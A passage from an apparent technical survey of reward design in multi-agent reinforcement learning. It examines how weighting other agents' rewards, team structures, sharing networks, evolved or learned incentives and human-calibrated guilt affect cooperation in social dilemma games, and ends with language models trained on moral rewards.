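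How a shaper uses its influence depends on its reward. In the language-model experiments, the researchers considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, but found that this moved the equilibrium to the one-sided outcome, where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. They instead raised the shaper's payoff only for mutual cooperation, so that it did best only if its partner cooperated too. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation, and the partner, still trained on its own payoffs, earned 2.86 per round.

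## What happens as the number of agents grows

Most of the games so far had two players, and few had more than seven. Adding agents makes a social term harder to design for four reasons. Each agent may have to put less weight on its own reward before cooperation is worthwhile. The effect of one agent's actions becomes harder to detect among everyone's rewards. The designer has many more weights to choose, and the agents need more information about one another's rewards.

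### The weight that cooperation requires

With more than two agents, a designer has to decide how to divide the weight on the others. Suppose each agent keeps a weight of s = 1 − α on its own reward and spreads the rest evenly, so that each of the other N − 1 agents gets (1 − s)/(N − 1). In the public goods game, where every player gets back k/N of each unit contributed, contributing one unit changes the giver's combined reward by

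s(k/N − 1) + (1 − s)k/N = k/N − s.

The agent gains by contributing if s, the weight on its own reward, is below k/N, and is indifferent if s equals k/N. With k = 3, this threshold is 0.6 in a group of five, 0.3 in a group of ten and 0.1 in a group of 30.

A designer could instead keep the weight on the agent's own reward at 1 and add w times the reward of each other agent. Contributing then increases the agent's combined reward if w is above (N − k)/(k(N − 1)). For k = 3, the two descriptions compare as follows.

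| Agents | Largest share s on own reward | Weight w on each other agent, if own weight is 1 | Total weight on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 9 |

However large the group becomes, the weight w that an agent must give each other agent's reward, relative to its own, stays below 1/k, here 0.33. But in a group of 30, the others' rewards together count nine times as much as its own in the reward it trains on.

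The share falls because the same total benefit from each contribution is divided among more people. If a cooperator instead gave up c to give every other player a fixed benefit b, evenly spread weights would make cooperation worthwhile whenever s is below b/(b + c), whatever the group size. Cleanup is closer to the public goods game, because a larger group has to divide the apples that one cleaner makes possible.

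### The largest share an agent can keep

In 2023, Willis and colleagues turned this kind of threshold into a general measure. A game's self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that all players can keep while cooperation is a dominant choice for everyone. They apply the measure to contracts they call reward exchange, in which players commit before the game to keep a share s of whatever they earn and divide the rest equally among the others. Because the players sign only once, nobody has to decide how much reward to transfer for each action.

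The self-interest level is never below 1/N in an N-player game that fits their definition of a social dilemma. At s = 1/N, every player receives an equal share of the group's total reward, and by definition each switch to cooperation raises that total, so each player gains by switching. This holds for groups of any size, but players in a large group may have to give away almost all of their reward. The lower bound is 0.5 for two players, 0.14 for seven and 0.01 for a hundred.

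In the Prisoner's Dilemma used in earlier sections, cooperation becomes dominant once α passes 0.4, so the self-interest level is 0.6. Willis and colleagues use a milder version that has a level of 0.75, in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. They get 2/3 for both Chicken, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, and a Stag Hunt with no penalty for hunting alone.

A contract at the self-interest level makes cooperation the best choice for players that have signed it, but some players may prefer not to sign. In one version of Chicken, a player that expects its opponent to cooperate without a contract can get 4 by defecting, compared with 3 under the contract.

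Equal shares also don't determine which agent does which job. Willis and colleagues give a three-player example where total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. If each player keeps 3/5 of its reward, there are three equally good equilibria, one for each possible defector, and the players have no way to choose between them. An unequal contract can fix the defector in advance and make that outcome dominant, but the players with the smallest share keep only 3/11 of their reward. A similar problem arises in Cleanup when a group needs some agents to clean and others to eat.

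### Levels measured in Harvest and Cleanup

The self-interest level of a grid game is too complicated to calculate, so in 2025 Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They began with a single agent and added others one at a time until there were seven, each learning only from its own reward. They then lowered s in steps and continued training, so cooperation had to replace selfish habits the agents had already learned. Their estimate was the largest s at which the collective return was not significantly below the best they measured.

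In Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents did well in all five runs, but groups of five to seven stripped the apple patches. In a larger group, each agent bears a smaller part of the loss from slower regrowth. When the seven agents began to share rewards, their average return was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. Willis and colleagues therefore place the level between these two values. For Cleanup, they place it between 0.25, where the average return was 4,613, and 0.29, where it was 4,173. At these levels, an agent values its own reward two to three times as much as any other single agent's.

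The estimates are rough because they come from five runs and a few widely spaced values of s. They also depend on where training starts. Agents that had only played alone also learned to cooperate at a somewhat higher s, but more slowly. Sharing did not solve every problem in Harvest, where seven agents with well-aligned rewards still collected less in total than one agent alone.

In a third game, five agents picked mushrooms, some that rewarded only the eater and some that also rewarded others. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the return. When Willis and colleagues compared mixtures of cooperative and selfish policies, the total was highest with one defector, so the game did not meet their definition of a social dilemma. Picking the shared mushrooms benefited even a selfish agent in the long run, although the game's designers had intended individual and group interests to conflict.

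### The selfishness level

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) gives an older measure of how much concern for others players must add. Each player receives its own payoff plus σ times the group's total payoff, and the selfishness level is the smallest σ at which some outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 6σ to each player and defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 + 5σ, so the selfishness level is 2.

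This agrees with the self-interest level of 0.6. The group's total includes the player's own payoff, so a player with σ = 2 gives its own payoff a weight of 3 and its partner's a weight of 2. Its own share is 3/5. For N players, the conversion is

s = (1 + σ)/(1 + Nσ).

In other games the measures can conflict, because an equilibrium is a weaker requirement than a dominant choice. The selfishness level of the Stag Hunt is 0, since mutual hunting is already an equilibrium and gives the highest total reward. Its self-interest level is 2/3 in the version without a penalty, because hunting must also be the better choice when the partner forages. A low selfishness level means a good outcome can last once the agents reach it, but learners may still settle on a worse one.

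The two numbers also respond very differently to group size. In the public goods game, the selfishness level is

(1 − k/N)/(k − 1).

When the multiplier k is 3, the selfishness level is 0.20 for five players, 0.35 for ten and 0.45 for 30, and it never exceeds 0.5. The self-interest level falls from 0.6 to 0.1 as the group grows from five players to 30. The selfishness level changes less because it multiplies a total that already grows with the group. Apt and Schäfer note that people's behavior is consistent with the formula, since they free-ride more in larger groups and less when k is higher.

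They also prove that several other models of altruism are equivalent to theirs after a change of scale. For 30 players in this game, the required altruism is 0.45 on their scale and 0.31 on the scale that Chen and colleagues use. It is 0.24 if a player weights its own payoff by 1 − δ and each other player's payoff by δ, and 0.93 if it mixes its own payoff with the group's average.

For some games, no σ is large enough. Apt and Schäfer prove this for the tragedy of the commons, in which players choose how much of a shared resource to use. When the group's total reward is at its maximum, a player that uses slightly more gains in proportion to the increase, while the group's loss grows only with the square of the increase. A player that values itself even slightly more than the others therefore always gains from a small enough increase.

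An infinite selfishness level rules out a perfect outcome, but a moderate social term can still recover most of the loss. Suppose five players use amounts of a shared resource that add up to X, and each receives its own amount times 1 − X. The best possible total payoff is 0.25. Selfish players reach a total of 0.139, while players that value each other's payoffs half as much as their own reach 0.234. At a weight of 0.9, they reach 0.2496.

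### One action among many rewards

An agent with the right weights still has to learn which of its actions help. Suppose an action raises the agent's own return by d, and each agent's return varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent trains on the sum of all N returns, the effect of the action is still d, but the standard deviation of the sum is √N. Averaging the returns divides both the effect and the noise by N, so the ratio of effect to noise is d/√N in either case.

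An agent trained on the rewards of N agents needs N times as many trials to detect an action's effect with the same confidence. If it can tell two actions apart after 32 trials of each when trained on its own reward, it needs 960 trials of each when trained on the rewards of 30 agents. Whether the effect becomes harder to detect as N grows also depends on who benefits from the action.

| What the action changes | Effect on the sum | Effect relative to noise |
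|---|---|---|
| the agent's own return, by d | d | d/√N |
| the public goods pot, by one contributed unit | k − 1 | (k − 1)/√N |
| every agent's return, by d | Nd | d√N |

An action that gives everyone the same benefit becomes easier to detect as the group grows, because the benefits add up faster than the noise. This advantage shrinks if chance affects all the agents together, such as when a poor season leaves everyone with fewer apples.

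Putting some extra weight on an agent's own reward makes the effects of its actions on itself easier to detect. Under the same assumptions, these effects are about 1.9 times as clear in a group of seven at s = 0.29 as under equal weights. This may be why, as Willis and colleagues suggest, the groups they trained at the self-interest level got the best returns in both Harvest and Cleanup, ahead of groups with a fully shared reward.

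In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version of the problem. In their model, teammates train on the average of their rewards. As the team grows, this average approaches a constant, and the information it carries about the team's behaviour falls to zero. The argument cannot apply to games in which one agent's action changes everyone's reward by the same amount, because the average then changes by that amount too, however large the team.

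They also prove that teammates can make useful work easier to learn. In their simplest example, visiting one place, the switch, turns on a reward at another. An agent alone gets no reward when it visits the switch. If a teammate is collecting the reward at the time, the agent at the switch immediately gets a share, and this is more likely in larger teams. A cleaner in Cleanup benefits in the same way when its teammates are eating apples.

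In an experiment based on this example, with two useless places added, a single agent earned 25 per cent of the best possible reward and a pair earned 67 per cent. Larger teams earned little more, and too many of their members visited the switch. In Cleanup, teams of two and four had the highest average reward. In a team of six, three agents specialised in cleaning, and two of them worked on the same stretch of river.

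Radke and colleagues kept the same Cleanup map for every team size, so larger teams had to share a limited supply of apples. This makes the result less clear, because the average reward would eventually fall even if every team played perfectly. The overlapping cleaners are better evidence than the average reward that the larger team had learned less well.

### Lazy agents

Du and colleagues explain that a single shared reward cannot show which agent's action earned it. One result is the lazy-agent problem, which Sunehag and colleagues described in 2017. After one agent has learned to do a task well, another may stop trying because its clumsy attempts interfere with the first agent.

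Suppose a skilled agent collects 10 apples per episode while an unskilled one stands still. When the unskilled agent starts to explore, it collects 1 apple but obstructs its partner, which then collects 8. The shared reward falls from 10 to 9, so the unskilled agent learns to stand still. If it had been trained on its own reward, it would have gained 1 and kept practising, and the pair might eventually have collected 15.

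Noise makes this problem worse but does not cause it. The unskilled agent's early attempts do lower the total reward, so measuring their effect more precisely would only teach the agent to stop trying sooner.

Sunehag and colleagues dealt with the problem by training a separate value estimate for each agent, such that the estimates add up to the team's. Radke and colleagues point out that such methods work only if the designer controls every agent's training and the population is fully cooperative. Treating the whole group as one learner is also impractical, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With nine actions each, five agents have 59,049 joint actions and ten have about 3.5 billion.

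Du and colleagues also describe an argument by Leibo and others that a growing population can help agents learn by pushing them to explore, which can break habits they would otherwise keep.

### A weight for every pair

With an even division of weights, the designer chooses only one number. If each agent can weight every other agent's reward differently, N agents need N(N − 1) weights, which is 20 for five agents and 870 for 30. Testing every combination of just three values for each of the 20 weights would take about 3.5 billion training runs.

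*Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath, 2022) represents these weights as a network, which the designer draws by hand. The weight on the connection from one agent to another sets how much the second agent's success counts toward the first agent's reward. Leaving out a connection sets its weight to zero, so the designer has far fewer weights to choose when the network is sparse.

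Whether agents can ignore most of the group depends on who affects whom. Willis and colleagues studied this in N-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and let each player choose whom to share its reward with. In each version, defecting gives a player 1, and cooperating gives the others a total of 3. The table shows the largest share that every player can keep in a group of 30.

| Who benefits when a player cooperates | Sharing evenly with everyone | Sharing with chosen players |
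|---|---|---|
| one neighbour in a ring | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| everyone in a ring, with the benefit halving at each step | 0.09 | about 0.43 |
| everyone equally | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In the first version, each player only has to give its one benefactor a reason to cooperate, and the share it can keep does not depend on the size of the ring. In the second, sharing with the two nearest players is enough, because more distant players have their own neighbours to motivate them. When everyone benefits equally, a player can share with one partner instead of 29, but it must still give away as much in total.

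The public goods game belongs to this last type. With 30 agents and k = 3, an agent that values only four others must give each of them a weight of 2.25 for every 1 it puts on itself, for a total of 9 on others, as before. The designer has 25 fewer weights to set per agent, but each agent still depends just as much on other agents' rewards.

Computing the best set of weights quickly becomes impractical as players are added. Willis and colleagues' program checks every combination of choices, and each extra player roughly triples its running time. It took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for 17. If the time kept tripling, 30 players would take more than four years.

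### Caring about a team

Dividing the population into teams keeps the number of weights small. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) give each agent three weights that add up to 1. One applies to its own reward, one to its team's average reward and one to the whole population's average reward. They tested 21 combinations of weights in Cleanup, with six agents in three teams of two.

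| Weight on self | Weight on team | Weight on everyone | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 306 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 250 |

With a fully shared reward, four agents typically cleaned and two picked apples. Moving 0.2 of the weight to each agent's own reward changed this to two cleaners and four pickers, and the average reward rose by a third. Every agent would also have earned more from this arrangement under the fully shared reward, but the agents didn't find it, probably because the cleaners already got a good reward from the pickers and had little reason to try anything else.

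The averages include the agent's own reward, so in the second row of the table, an agent's own reward has a weight of 0.33 and each other agent's reward has a weight of 0.13. This ratio of 2.5 to 1 is at the upper end of the range that Willis and colleagues later estimated for seven agents in Cleanup. The two studies used different versions of the game, so the match may be partly coincidence. In both, however, a fully shared reward was not the best choice.

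In the third row, agents put no weight on the rewards of the four agents outside their team, yet the group did almost as well. In a typical run, two teams each divided into a cleaner and a picker, and both members of the third team picked. Two cleaners were enough for everyone, so the third team could free-ride without ruining the outcome. This arrangement might do worse on a larger river that needed three cleaners.

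Radke and colleagues report high equality in these groups, but they calculated equality from the rewards after sharing. By that measure, fully shared rewards are perfectly equal even if one agent eats every apple. Unless agents actually transfer their rewards, as under a contract, the cleaners still end the episode with few apples.

The same study placed 25 agents in five teams and paired them at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating lowered an agent's own reward by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Agents that valued only their team's reward learned to cooperate with teammates, and almost all of them also cooperated with agents from other teams. They could see which team a partner belonged to, and defecting against an outsider would have given their team more in any single meeting. Radke and colleagues suggest that good experiences with teammates carried over to others. However,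 agents with this team-only reward learned to cooperate in only five of the nine settings tested.

### Caring about neighbours

Unlike teams, which divide a population into separate groups, a network can connect agents in overlapping ones. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) justifies connecting only neighbours by arguing that when an agent's reward depends directly on what its neighbours do, more distant agents can affect it only indirectly, by changing the situations it meets later. In its method, agents learn what proportion of their reward to give each neighbour, so the designer only has to supply the network.

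Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, tested fixed networks in Harvest and Cleanup with groups of five, seven, nine and 20 agents. Each agent trained on its own reward plus the full reward of every agent it cared about. They compared three rules for choosing those agents:

- Under the first rule, agents cared about all their direct neighbours. In Cleanup, an agent with the most connections always became the main cleaner and earned the least. In a star network, the central agent did nothing but clean in all five runs.
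- Under the second, agents cared only about neighbours with whom they formed a triangle. The members of a triangle divided into cleaners and pickers, while agents outside it picked apples and never cleaned.
- Under the third, agents cared about neighbours on the shortest path to the most central agent. That agent now picked apples and did almost no cleaning, and the others cleaned for it.

The same network can therefore give its central agent the lowest or the highest reward, depending on whether that agent is rewarded for the others' reward or they are rewarded for its. In the Stag Hunt experiments described earlier, making the central agent of a star prosocial helped the group coordinate, but in Cleanup the central agent gives up some of its own reward for the group to succeed.

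In Harvest, well-connected agents often used the fining beam more than others and collected less. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as the well-connected agents protecting their neighbours' apples from agents that took too many. In the star network, the central agent learned this behaviour in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fined one another indiscriminately, and the collective return was the lowest of any network.

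These results combine the effect of having many connections with the effect of giving more total weight to others' rewards. Gao and Ventresca add up the neighbours' rewards without dividing by the number of neighbours, so the central agent of a five-agent star puts only a fifth of its weight on its own reward, while each outer agent puts half. Averaging the neighbours' rewards would make this share half for every agent, which would separate the two effects and might spread the cleaning more evenly.

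### Access to everyone's rewards

The amount of information an agent needs depends on the form of its social term. If the term weights all the other agents equally, the agent needs only the group's total reward, from which it can subtract its own. The remainder is the partner's exact reward in a pair, but only the sum of the others' rewards in a large group. With inequity aversion or separate weights for each pair, the agent needs every other agent's individual reward, so each agent in a group of 30 has to receive 29 rewards on every step.

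These readings may be unavailable when the agents belong to different owners. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023) points out that an owner may want to change an agent's reward function without others noticing, or may forbid sharing it. In its method, each agent learns what proportion of its reward to give to others. The recipient sees the amount but not the proportion, so it cannot work out what the giver earned. How much an agent values the others then depends on what they choose to give it, whereas with a hand-designed term the agent's own designer sets those weights.

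Another approach replaces individual rewards with a rating of the group's results. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), the agents share a reward model trained on ratings of whole episodes. Changing the rating standard changed whether the agents pursued sustainability, equality or peace. The designer no longer has to choose a weight for each agent, but someone must still choose the standard. Rating an episode for equality also requires knowing how much each agent received. So far the method has been tried in only one environment.

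## What happens when goals, partners or games change

Most of the experiments described so far tested agents in the same game and with the same partners as in training. In practice, a partner's goal may change, a new partner may replace it, or the agent may move to a different task. Any of these changes can make a social term useless or harmful.

### When the partner's goal moves

Suppose a helper can open a door at a cost of 1, and its partner gains 10 from what is behind it. With α = 0.5, opening the door gives the helper a mixed reward of

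0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 10 = 4.5,

while doing nothing gives 0, so the helper learns to open it. The partner's goal then moves behind a second door. Opening the first door now brings the partner nothing, and the helper's mixed reward for doing so is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5.

What the helper does next depends on how its social term gets the partner's reward and on whether training continues.

| Set-up | Training reward for opening the old door | What the helper does |
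|---|---|---|
| live readings, training continues | −0.5 | stops opening it and can learn to open the new one |
| live readings, training has ended | none | keeps opening it |
| old goal written into the term | 4.5 | keeps opening it, however long it trains |

A designer might write the old goal into the term by counting 10 for the partner whenever the first door opens. The helper's training reward then stays at 4.5, and only the game rewards show that the pair now loses 1 each time instead of gaining 9. The objection that a designer must know the partner's goal in advance therefore applies to this helper, but not to one that keeps learning from live readings of the partner's reward.

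Relearning takes time even with live readings. If the helper's estimate of the old door's value starts at 4.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, it opens that door 22 more times before the estimate falls below zero. The helper also has to discover the second door. If it tries that door at random on 1% of attempts, it needs 100 attempts on average to see the benefit once. A helper that has stopped exploring may open neither door.

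A helper whose training has ended can still adapt to a partner's new goal if it trained with goals behind both doors and can see which one the partner wants. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* includes a similar game, in which two agents divide hats, books and balls. In each round, each type of item is worth either 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents can see all the values. The partner's goals change every round, but a fixed policy can respond because it was trained on such changes. If nothing shows the new goal, the helper has to infer it from the partner's behaviour, which may fit many different rewards.

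Bahrpeyma distinguishes changing the parameters of an added reward from using a fixed rule whose value depends on the situation. If the formula rewards opening the first door and the goal moves to the second, the designer must change the parameters, and must do so again each time the goal moves. A rule that rewards the helper for opening whichever door its partner wants can stay the same, provided the helper can tell which door that is.

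### Weights chosen for one game

A change in the game can also make the weight α the wrong size. In the door example, opening the first door is worthwhile for the helper if α is above 1/11. Suppose opening the second door lowers the helper's reward by 4 and raises its partner's by 6. This still increases the pair's total, but it is worthwhile for the helper only if α is above 0.4. A helper with α = 0.2 would open the first door and leave the second closed, even with perfect information about its partner's reward.

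Experimenters usually choose the weight separately for each game. McKee and colleagues tested several values of w, the weight on the difference between an agent's actual and target SVO angles, in groups of 20 agents that all had a target of 90°. Collective return was highest at 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. They then used these weights for every population of 30 agents, including those with much lower targets. Some of those populations might have done better with another weight.

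The form of the term may also need to change between games. Aversion to earning more than other agents worked in Cleanup, while aversion to earning less worked in Harvest, so a designer who moves an agent between these games can't just rescale its social term.

### Meeting new partners

According to Du and colleagues, an agent that meets strangers must cooperate with those who will cooperate in return and resist those who try to exploit it. They consider varied partners during training a central requirement. One way to vary the partners is to give them different social terms.

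McKee and colleagues compared populations whose agents had varied social value orientation (SVO) targets with populations whose agents all had the same target. In HarvestPatch, the agent with the median reward earned 27.8 on average in the varied populations and 15.8 in the uniform ones. In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2.

McKee and colleagues treat this median as a sign that agents have learned policies that work in many different groups. The median does reveal when a few agents collect nearly everything, which the collective return can hide. But every partner came from the agent's own population, so a high median doesn't show how well the agent would do with unfamiliar partners. The varied and uniform populations also differed in their average targets.

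Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested agents with partners they had never met. They first trained agents on a weighted-sum form of SVO, like the one Mohamed and colleagues used:

rᵢ cos θ + r̄₋ᵢ sin θ,

where r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the others. In a two-player game, this is a mixed reward with

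α = sin θ / (sin θ + cos θ),

apart from its overall scale. The angles were −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. At 60° and 75°, α is 0.63 and 0.79. At −15°, an agent gains when its partner loses.

Madhushani and colleagues then fixed these agents' policies and trained a new, selfish agent to play against them. In the three two-player games, players walked around collecting tokens for cooperation or defection, and their payoffs depended on the tokens they held when they met. They tested the new agent with ten types of partner, including some that always cooperated, some that always defected and some that played tit-for-tat. A fourth game was the five-player mushroom game from the previous section.

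The table gives average scores. In each test, the best of the agents compared gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

| Game | Trained against partners with varied SVO | Trained against selfish partners | Selfish agents from the original groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

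In the Stag Hunt, the new agent trained with varied partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The selfish partners all defected, so an agent trained against them learned only to defect. In Chicken, the agent trained with varied partners learned to do the opposite of what its partner did. It did well against pure cooperators but worse against partners that cooperated about 40 per cent of the time.

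In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the varied partners either always cooperated or always defected. This fits the theory. The payoffs are the same as in earlier sections, so cooperation becomes dominant at α = 0.4. At 60° and 75°, α is above that threshold, while at 0° and −15° defection is dominant. A selfish agent does best by always defecting against partners that never respond to its behaviour. The new agent learned to do this, so it missed the chance to cooperate with test partners that would have reciprocated.

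The Stag Hunt gain of 0.02 is weak evidence, because agents that all defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma differed in score by about 0.04, which Madhushani and colleagues could not explain. Varied skill may matter more than varied SVO in some games. In the mushroom game, agents that also trained against earlier, less skilled versions of their partners scored 0.764 with varied SVO and 0.846 with selfish partners.

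The agents in these tests had no social term of their own, so the study shows what social terms can do for an agent's training partners. It does not test how well an agent with a fixed weight on others' rewards would cope with the same strangers.

### Evolving the social term

A designer can let an algorithm choose the weights instead. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), Wang, Hughes and colleagues replaced the formula for the social term with a small neural network. Its inputs were running sums of all five agents' rewards, with older rewards counting less, and its output was added to an agent's game reward. An algorithm modelled on natural selection adjusted the network's 14 parameters.

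In each episode, five agents with different policies used the same reward network. Policies were selected based on the reward each agent earned for itself, and reward networks based on the collective return. Successful ones were copied with small random changes.

This separation was essential when groups formed at random. When each agent had its own reward network, selecting networks by their agent's individual return favoured selfish terms. These agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without a social term, and only moderately better in Harvest. Agents with the shared network did about as well as agents with hand-designed inequity aversion. Individual networks also worked if cooperative agents played only with other cooperative agents, but this required a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent had been.

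The networks evolved differently in the two games. In Cleanup, a simple term that rewarded an agent when others got apples was enough. In Harvest, the network combined two large effects with opposite signs, perhaps because agents had to notice when others were taking too much. Wang and colleagues present this difference as a reason to evolve the weights, since a designer may not be able to predict which weights a game needs. The difference also suggests that a network evolved for one game may not suit another.

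The researchers still chose much of the system by hand, including the network's inputs and shape, how quickly old rewards faded, and collective return as the measure of performance. Selecting for collective return can favour a reward term that produces a large total but divides it badly among the agents. The agents also needed to observe everyone's rewards exactly. Replacing past rewards with estimates of future ones gave worse and less stable results, probably because the estimates were poor early in training.

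### Letting the partner pay

Another approach lets agents learn how to reward one another. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent has an incentive function, a network that takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs how much reward to give them. Training estimates how a reward will change the recipient's next policy update, and how that change will affect the giver's game reward. It then adjusts the incentive function to increase the giver's game reward minus a penalty for giving rewards.

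In the two-player version of Escape Room used to test the method, one agent can open the door by pulling the lever, and the penalties and rewards match the door example. The agent at the door learned to reward the one at the lever, and the pair's total came close to the maximum of 9. Ordinary learners ended with a negative total. Learners that could give rewards as one of their normal actions sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely, because giving a reward usually changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes.

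In principle, this arrangement handles a moving goal well. The agent that wants the door opened transfers reward to the helper, so when it wants a different door opened, it has a reason to stop rewarding the helper for the old door and start rewarding it for the new one. The helper doesn't need to estimate its partner's goal, but it must still be learning for these rewards to change its behavior.

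In Cleanup with two agents, one learned to clean while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected more than inequity-averse agents and nearly as much as a single learner controlling both. Earlier in training, the incentive function rewarded cleaning waste clearly more than firing the cleaning beam and missing. But after 40,000 episodes it also rewarded misses, probably because the partner by then always cleaned successfully. It could therefore have rewarded a new partner that was worse at cleaning even when that partner missed.

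Yang and colleagues set several parts of the method by hand. They chose the maximum reward one agent could give another, 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other two games, so that it could outweigh what the recipient lost by cooperating. If pulling the lever in the two-player Escape Room carried a penalty of 3, a reward of 2 would no longer be enough. They also set the penalty for giving rewards and a minimum amount of random exploration. Recipients could not refuse a reward.

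The method does not guarantee a fair result either. When an agent that could reward others trained with an ordinary selfish learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself. Their total reward was lower than under mutual cooperation.

### Measuring a weight in people

In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) took the weight from human data instead of tuning it. They used an existing experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for themselves and a partner. Participants regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. From these ratings, they estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered a participant's happiness when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They called this difference the guilt weight, g, and estimated it at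 1.118.

They then trained two agents on a similar task. When an agent chose the lottery and its partner got less than the lottery's average payoff, the agent lost g times the shortfall. Suppose a lottery pays 15 above or below its average with equal probability, and g is 1.118. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 15 × 1.118, or about 8.4, so the agent should choose the lottery only if its average payoff is at least that much higher than the safe payoff.

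| Guilt weight g | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 |
| people in the experiment | 0.484 |

The measured weight came closest to the human rate, but the measurement is very uncertain. Its standard error was 7.39, so a 95 per cent interval would run from about −13 to 16. The data are compatible with no guilt, or with much more guilt than the estimate. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the effect is not statistically significant and treat the number as a starting estimate.

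The estimate is also measured in points of happiness per bad outcome, while the penalty uses it as a multiplier on lost payoff. Nothing in the data shows that these units should match, so the close fit may be a coincidence. People may also choose safe payments because they dislike risk, so a guilt penalty could reproduce their caution for the wrong reason. Each weight had only one training run, so the small difference between 1 and 1.118 is hard to interpret.

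Even a precise estimate would have left other choices to the designers. Mehta and Shah chose the form of the penalty and built a task to match the human one. They limit their conclusion to tasks that closely resemble the original experiment, so using the same weight in Cleanup or Harvest would require new evidence.

### A weight that changes with the situation

In some situations, the right amount of concern for another person depends on what that person is doing at that moment. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied this in a simulated road crossing. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both could change speed at any time. The player who passed first earned a 50-point bonus. Players lost points for changing speed and received a large penalty for a collision.

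Each player's SVO angle was calculated at every moment of 3,456 encounters between people. In the best encounters, the two angles soon added up to about 90°, because one player went ahead while the other yielded. If one player is at 20°, for example, the other should be at about 70°. The sum stayed below 90° when both raced to cross and rose above it when both held back.

They gave language models this rule and two others in their instructions: make the outcome predictable, and let the player with the advantage go first. The rules improved how five models dealt with recorded human behaviour. A smaller system trained to follow the rules then played with people in real time, and the pairs' total score was 43 per cent higher than that of two-person pairs. The comparison tests the three rules together, so it does not show how much the changing SVO contributed.

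The designers still wrote the scoring rule and turned the 90° pattern into a target. That target suits a game in which one player should go first, but it can fail in other games. In a weighted sum, angles of 20° and 70° correspond to α of about 0.27 and 0.73. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with α = 0.73 always cooperates and one with α = 0.27 defects against a cooperator, so the rule that helps a pedestrian and a driver would lead the second agent to exploit the first.

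### Language models trained on both players' payoffs

Researchers have also used social terms to train language models, which bring habits and knowledge from earlier training to each new game. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2, a small model with about two billion parameters, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One version of the reward, which they call utilitarian, was the sum of both players' payoffs, equivalent to α = 0.5. Another was based on a moral rule about the model's actions rather than their consequences.

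Training on a moral reward could make a model drop a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. As with the helper that relearns which door to open, the designer changed the reward and continued training. Some strategies learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma also carried over to several other matrix games.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that these test games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a general principle. A model that cooperates in a new game may have learned to raise the total payoff, or it may have learned to choose whichever option looks cooperative.

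A game in which these motives lead to different choices could show which one a model has learned. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier sections, a lone defector gets 10, so the two players together get 10 if only one defects and 6 if both cooperate. A model that had learned to maximise the total would defect against a cooperator, so one that cooperated would have learned something else, perhaps a fairer rule than the one its designers rewarded.

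*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used worked examples instead of reinforcement learning. It calculated the best choices for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, then trained GPT-4o to imitate them. The training also changed the model's behaviour in other games, but not always consistently. The examples assumed fixed probabilities for what the other player would do. If real partners behave differently, the choices the model learned may no longer be the best ones, even for a player with the same preferences.

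Defining success remains a problem even when agents are trained or selected for a social goal in several games. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested a Qwen model in four games using a measure of group welfare. Without optimisation, the model never achieved the group's goal in two of them, a shared-resource game and a public goods game with a threshold. Two optimisation methods produced high success rates in these games, but across the study more cooperative behaviour did not always lead to more success or higher welfare. When a public good needs only a certain number of contributors, for instance, any further contribution is wasted. One of the methods also relied on targets written separately for each game.

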